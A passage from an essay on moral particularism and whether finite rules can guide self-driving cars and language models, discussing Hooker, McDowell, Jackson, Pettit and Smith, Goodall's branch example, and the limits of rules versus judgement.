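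The lack of a stopping point is a more serious problem, and how serious depends on whether the exceptions interact. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts can matter. If each works separately, 20 exceptions are enough. If the effect of each can depend on all the others, a complete rule may need an answer for each of the 2²⁰ combinations, which is just over a million. Real cases probably lie in between. For example, an owner's consent usually makes it acceptable to damage the fence, but not if the fence keeps cattle off a railway line.

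A rule a million lines long would be hard to write, but it would still be finite, so its length doesn't prove that finite principles don't exist. To reach that conclusion, a particularist has to claim that infinitely many facts can matter, or that no finite formula combines them. Hooker reports that some particularists think any fact could matter in some situation. The philosopher Selim Berker objects that denying any finite way of combining reasons creates a problem for particularists. They explain a reason as something that "counts in favour" of an action, and Berker argues that this phrase means little without an account of how the counting leads to a verdict.

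Hooker also offers a way to write rules with fewer exceptions. Someone who has to steal a stranger's change to phone for an ambulance does the right thing, but the theft still counts against the action. The principle against stealing needs no exception for ambulances, because other principles outweigh it in this case. Similarly, damage to property could always count against a manoeuvre, and saving the guide dog would outweigh it. Whether a reason is outweighed or cancelled matters after the crash. Hooker notes that a person who rightly breaks a promise still owes an apology. If a car rightly wrecks a fence to save a guide dog, its operator should presumably pay for the fence. But if the owner wanted the fence gone, the reason against wrecking it is cancelled, and the owner has nothing to claim.

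Hooker's method works well for exceptions that people can foresee and a car can detect, which probably covers most situations a car will meet. Like Ross's, it still requires people to do the weighing. Somebody must judge that the guide dog outweighs the parked car before the machine can use that judgement.

### A principle that nobody can state

The failure to write a complete code may show only that people aren't good at describing what they know. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith developed this reply in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with how moral judgements change as people learn more facts. Someone hears that a person broke a promise and judges the action wrong. They then learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and decide the action was right. When they learn that many more people died as a result, they judge it wrong again.

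The property rule produces similar reversals. Knocking down a fence with a car seems wrong until we learn that it saved a guide dog. The verdict may change again if the fence was keeping forty sheep off a motorway. People follow these changes easily and often agree about them, which suggests that the judgements follow a pattern.

Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out the argument, which goes roughly like this:

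1. People learn a word such as "wrong" from a limited number of examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to cases they have never met.
3. The best explanation is that wrong actions have something in common, which people have picked up from the examples.
4. Wrong actions therefore share a pattern that does not itself consist of moral properties, whether or not anybody can state it.

A moral pattern could be a very long list of features, where each case has at least one of them. Wittgenstein claimed that games have nothing in common except overlapping resemblances, like those between members of a family. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that every game would still have at least one feature from a certain list, and that this is itself a pattern.

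Tsu gives several challenges to this, including one from the philosopher Jay Garfield. Somebody should have stated the pattern by now if it is short, and it is hard to see how children learn it if it is enormously long. Grammar provides a partial answer, because children learn its rules years before they can describe any of them, and linguists still haven't described them all. McDowell preferred a different explanation of learning, in which a few examples change which similarities a pupil notices, and the pupil doesn't have to guess a hidden formula. Both explanations are plausible, and the ability to judge new cases doesn't show which is right.

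The argument does show that the lack of a written code doesn't prove that morality has no finite principles. But it is little help to anyone who has to write rules for a car, because a manufacturer can't publish a principle that nobody can state, and a regulator can't check whether a car follows it.

### Rules for one narrow job

McDowell was writing about how to live, which is a much broader problem than how to drive. A car can brake, steer, wait or carry on, and it can detect a limited range of facts. Anderson and Anderson found a rule for their medical dilemma partly because the problem was so small. A designer might likewise hope to write rules for driving, or at least for driving near animals, without settling the rest of ethics.

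A narrow job also makes some exceptions irrelevant. A car can't detect who owns a fence or whether the owner would accept damage to it, so an exception for willing owners would never apply unless owners could register their consent in advance. The best rule for a car depends on what the car can detect, so it can be much shorter than a complete account of when it is right to damage a fence.

But driving has less definite limits than the medical dilemma. Goodall uses an example from Lin: a tree branch has fallen across a car's lane on a road with a double yellow line. A reasonable driver crosses the line to go round the branch if nothing is coming the other way, but a car that follows the law to the letter waits until somebody clears it. Lawmakers could add an exception for such cases, but Goodall points out that they would have to define words like "obstruction" and "safe" for a machine that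 can never identify objects with complete certainty.

Engineers can define much of "safe" with arithmetic. Suppose the car passes the branch at 20 km/h (5.6 metres per second) and travels 30 metres in the oncoming lane.

- It is in that lane for 30 ÷ 5.6 = 5.4 seconds.
- An oncoming vehicle at 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second) covers 22.2 × 5.4 = 120 metres in that time.
- The car therefore needs to see at least 30 + 120 = 150 metres of empty road before it pulls out, plus a margin.

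Somebody has to choose the margin by trading off delay against risk, but the car can then apply the rule exactly.

"Obstruction" is harder. A queue of cars at a red light blocks the lane as completely as a branch does, but overtaking it on the wrong side of the road would be dangerous. A delivery van with its hazard lights on is usually an obstruction, but not if it has stopped to let children cross. A family of ducks blocks the lane for a minute and then leaves. An engineer can write a rule for each of these cases after thinking of it. Drivers deal with them because they understand why whatever is in front of them has stopped.

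Goodall argues that applying rules usually takes some common sense. He gives the example of a car that follows Asimov's First Law, which forbids harming people, and so refuses to brake before a collision because braking would give its passengers whiplash. He grants that the problem would be solved if enough laws covered nearly every ethical situation in terms a computer could understand, but in 2014 he thought existing law came nowhere near this.

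Local rules therefore work well for situations that designers can describe in advance, such as an animal of known size on a clear road, but less well for a city street, where people might do anything in front of the car.

### Why a flawed rule can beat good judgement

A rule can be worth having even if it gives some wrong answers. Hooker asks readers to imagine two farmers, Patty and Gerry, who each offer to help with your harvest next month if you help with theirs now. Neither the law nor concern for their reputation will make them keep the promise, so only their moral views can. Patty, a particularist, thinks a promise may or may not count for anything next month. Gerry thinks a fair promise always counts, though a family emergency could outweigh it. Knowing only this, most people would make the deal with Gerry.

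Gerry's principles aren't exact. Hooker admits that a one-in-a-million risk to a relative's life would be too small to excuse him for breaking a promise, that a one-in-two risk would be enough, and that the threshold between them is unclear. But the principles limit what can go wrong, because only a few kinds of fact can release him. A person who thought it was always wrong to break a promise would be even more reliable, but Hooker thinks that person would be mistaken. A designer may therefore have to trade some of a rule's predictability for correctness, or the reverse.

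Dancy replies that a particularist can have firm convictions about each case, and that a principled person who refuses to compromise may be doing so on the wrong issue. This is a reasonable defence of a friend whose character one knows, but it works less well for strangers. Cyclists and oncoming drivers have to predict what a car will do without knowing anything about its judgement.

Time pressure strengthens the case for rules. In the virtual-reality study by Sütfeld and colleagues, drivers with one second to choose failed to use an empty lane 12% of the time. If the unimproved property rule gave the wrong answer in 1% of encounters with animals (an invented figure), because of guide dogs, rare species and the like, it would be wrong 1,000 times in 100,000 encounters. Drivers who erred as often as those in the study would be wrong 12,000 times. Many of the drivers' errors were probably slips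 rather than bad moral judgements, but slips do the same harm.

McDowell's virtuous person could still do better than the rule. But McDowell allowed that seeing the right answer can take such a person effort, and designers have more time for that than drivers do. If cars keep hitting guide dogs to avoid damaging fences, somebody will complain, and the company can add an exception to the rule.

For machines, this is the most successful reply to particularism, because it doesn't depend on morality having a code. But consistency is only valuable when the rule is roughly right. A car that always ran over animals to avoid scratching a hedge would be very predictable, but its rule would give too little weight to the animals' lives.

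### What language models change

A language model can read "do not damage property to save an animal unless the property is practically worthless", look at a picture of a rotten fence and apply the exception, even though nobody has defined "practically worthless". Goodall's claim that computers are capable only of literal interpretation was fair in 2014 but no longer is.

McDowell described how people teach a moral outlook by giving rough generalisations and a few examples, adding "and so on", and relying on the listener to understand what they mean. For most of the history of computing, no machine could follow that kind of instruction, but language models can much of the time, so designers no longer have to define every term before a machine can use it. A model with a camera and a little time can now easily handle Goodall's example of the branch. It could also distinguish the branch from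 a queue at a red light, and might work out why somebody is kneeling beside the car.

This doesn't show that a machine could apply stated principles without further judgement, because the model supplies the judgement that the rule leaves out. At the unclear edges that Hart described, the model will give an answer about the snail even though the people who wrote the rule never decided whether snails count, so its output in effect settles that question for them.

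Wittgenstein's pupil illustrates the remaining risk. A model may handle 1,000 test cases as everyone expects and then handle the next in a way nobody expects, as the pupil does when he writes 1,004 after 1,000. McDowell didn't think people should worry about this with one another, because human nature and a shared way of life lead them to go on in the same way. A model has learned from what people have written, which helps, but it doesn't share their way of life, so there is less reason to assume that it will go on as they would. In *HarvestBench*, for example, irrelevant wording changed models' choices.

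Language models also leave open whether right answers follow from finitely many principles. A model is a finite list of numbers with a finite procedure for using them, so its judgements all follow from something finite. But even if a model judged as well as a wise person in every test, it might fail on a new case, because tests can cover only some of the possible cases.

A list of numbers is also not a principle in the philosophers' sense. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that two situations can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way, so a table that matched every possible situation, in full detail, with its correct verdict would never be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides agree that such a table wouldn't count as a set of moral principles, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing. Billions of trained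 numbers look more like a compressed version of that table than like Ross's list of duties. If a model judged well, McDowell could say that it had acquired something like a sensitivity, while Jackson, Pettit and Smith could say that it had found the pattern nobody could state.
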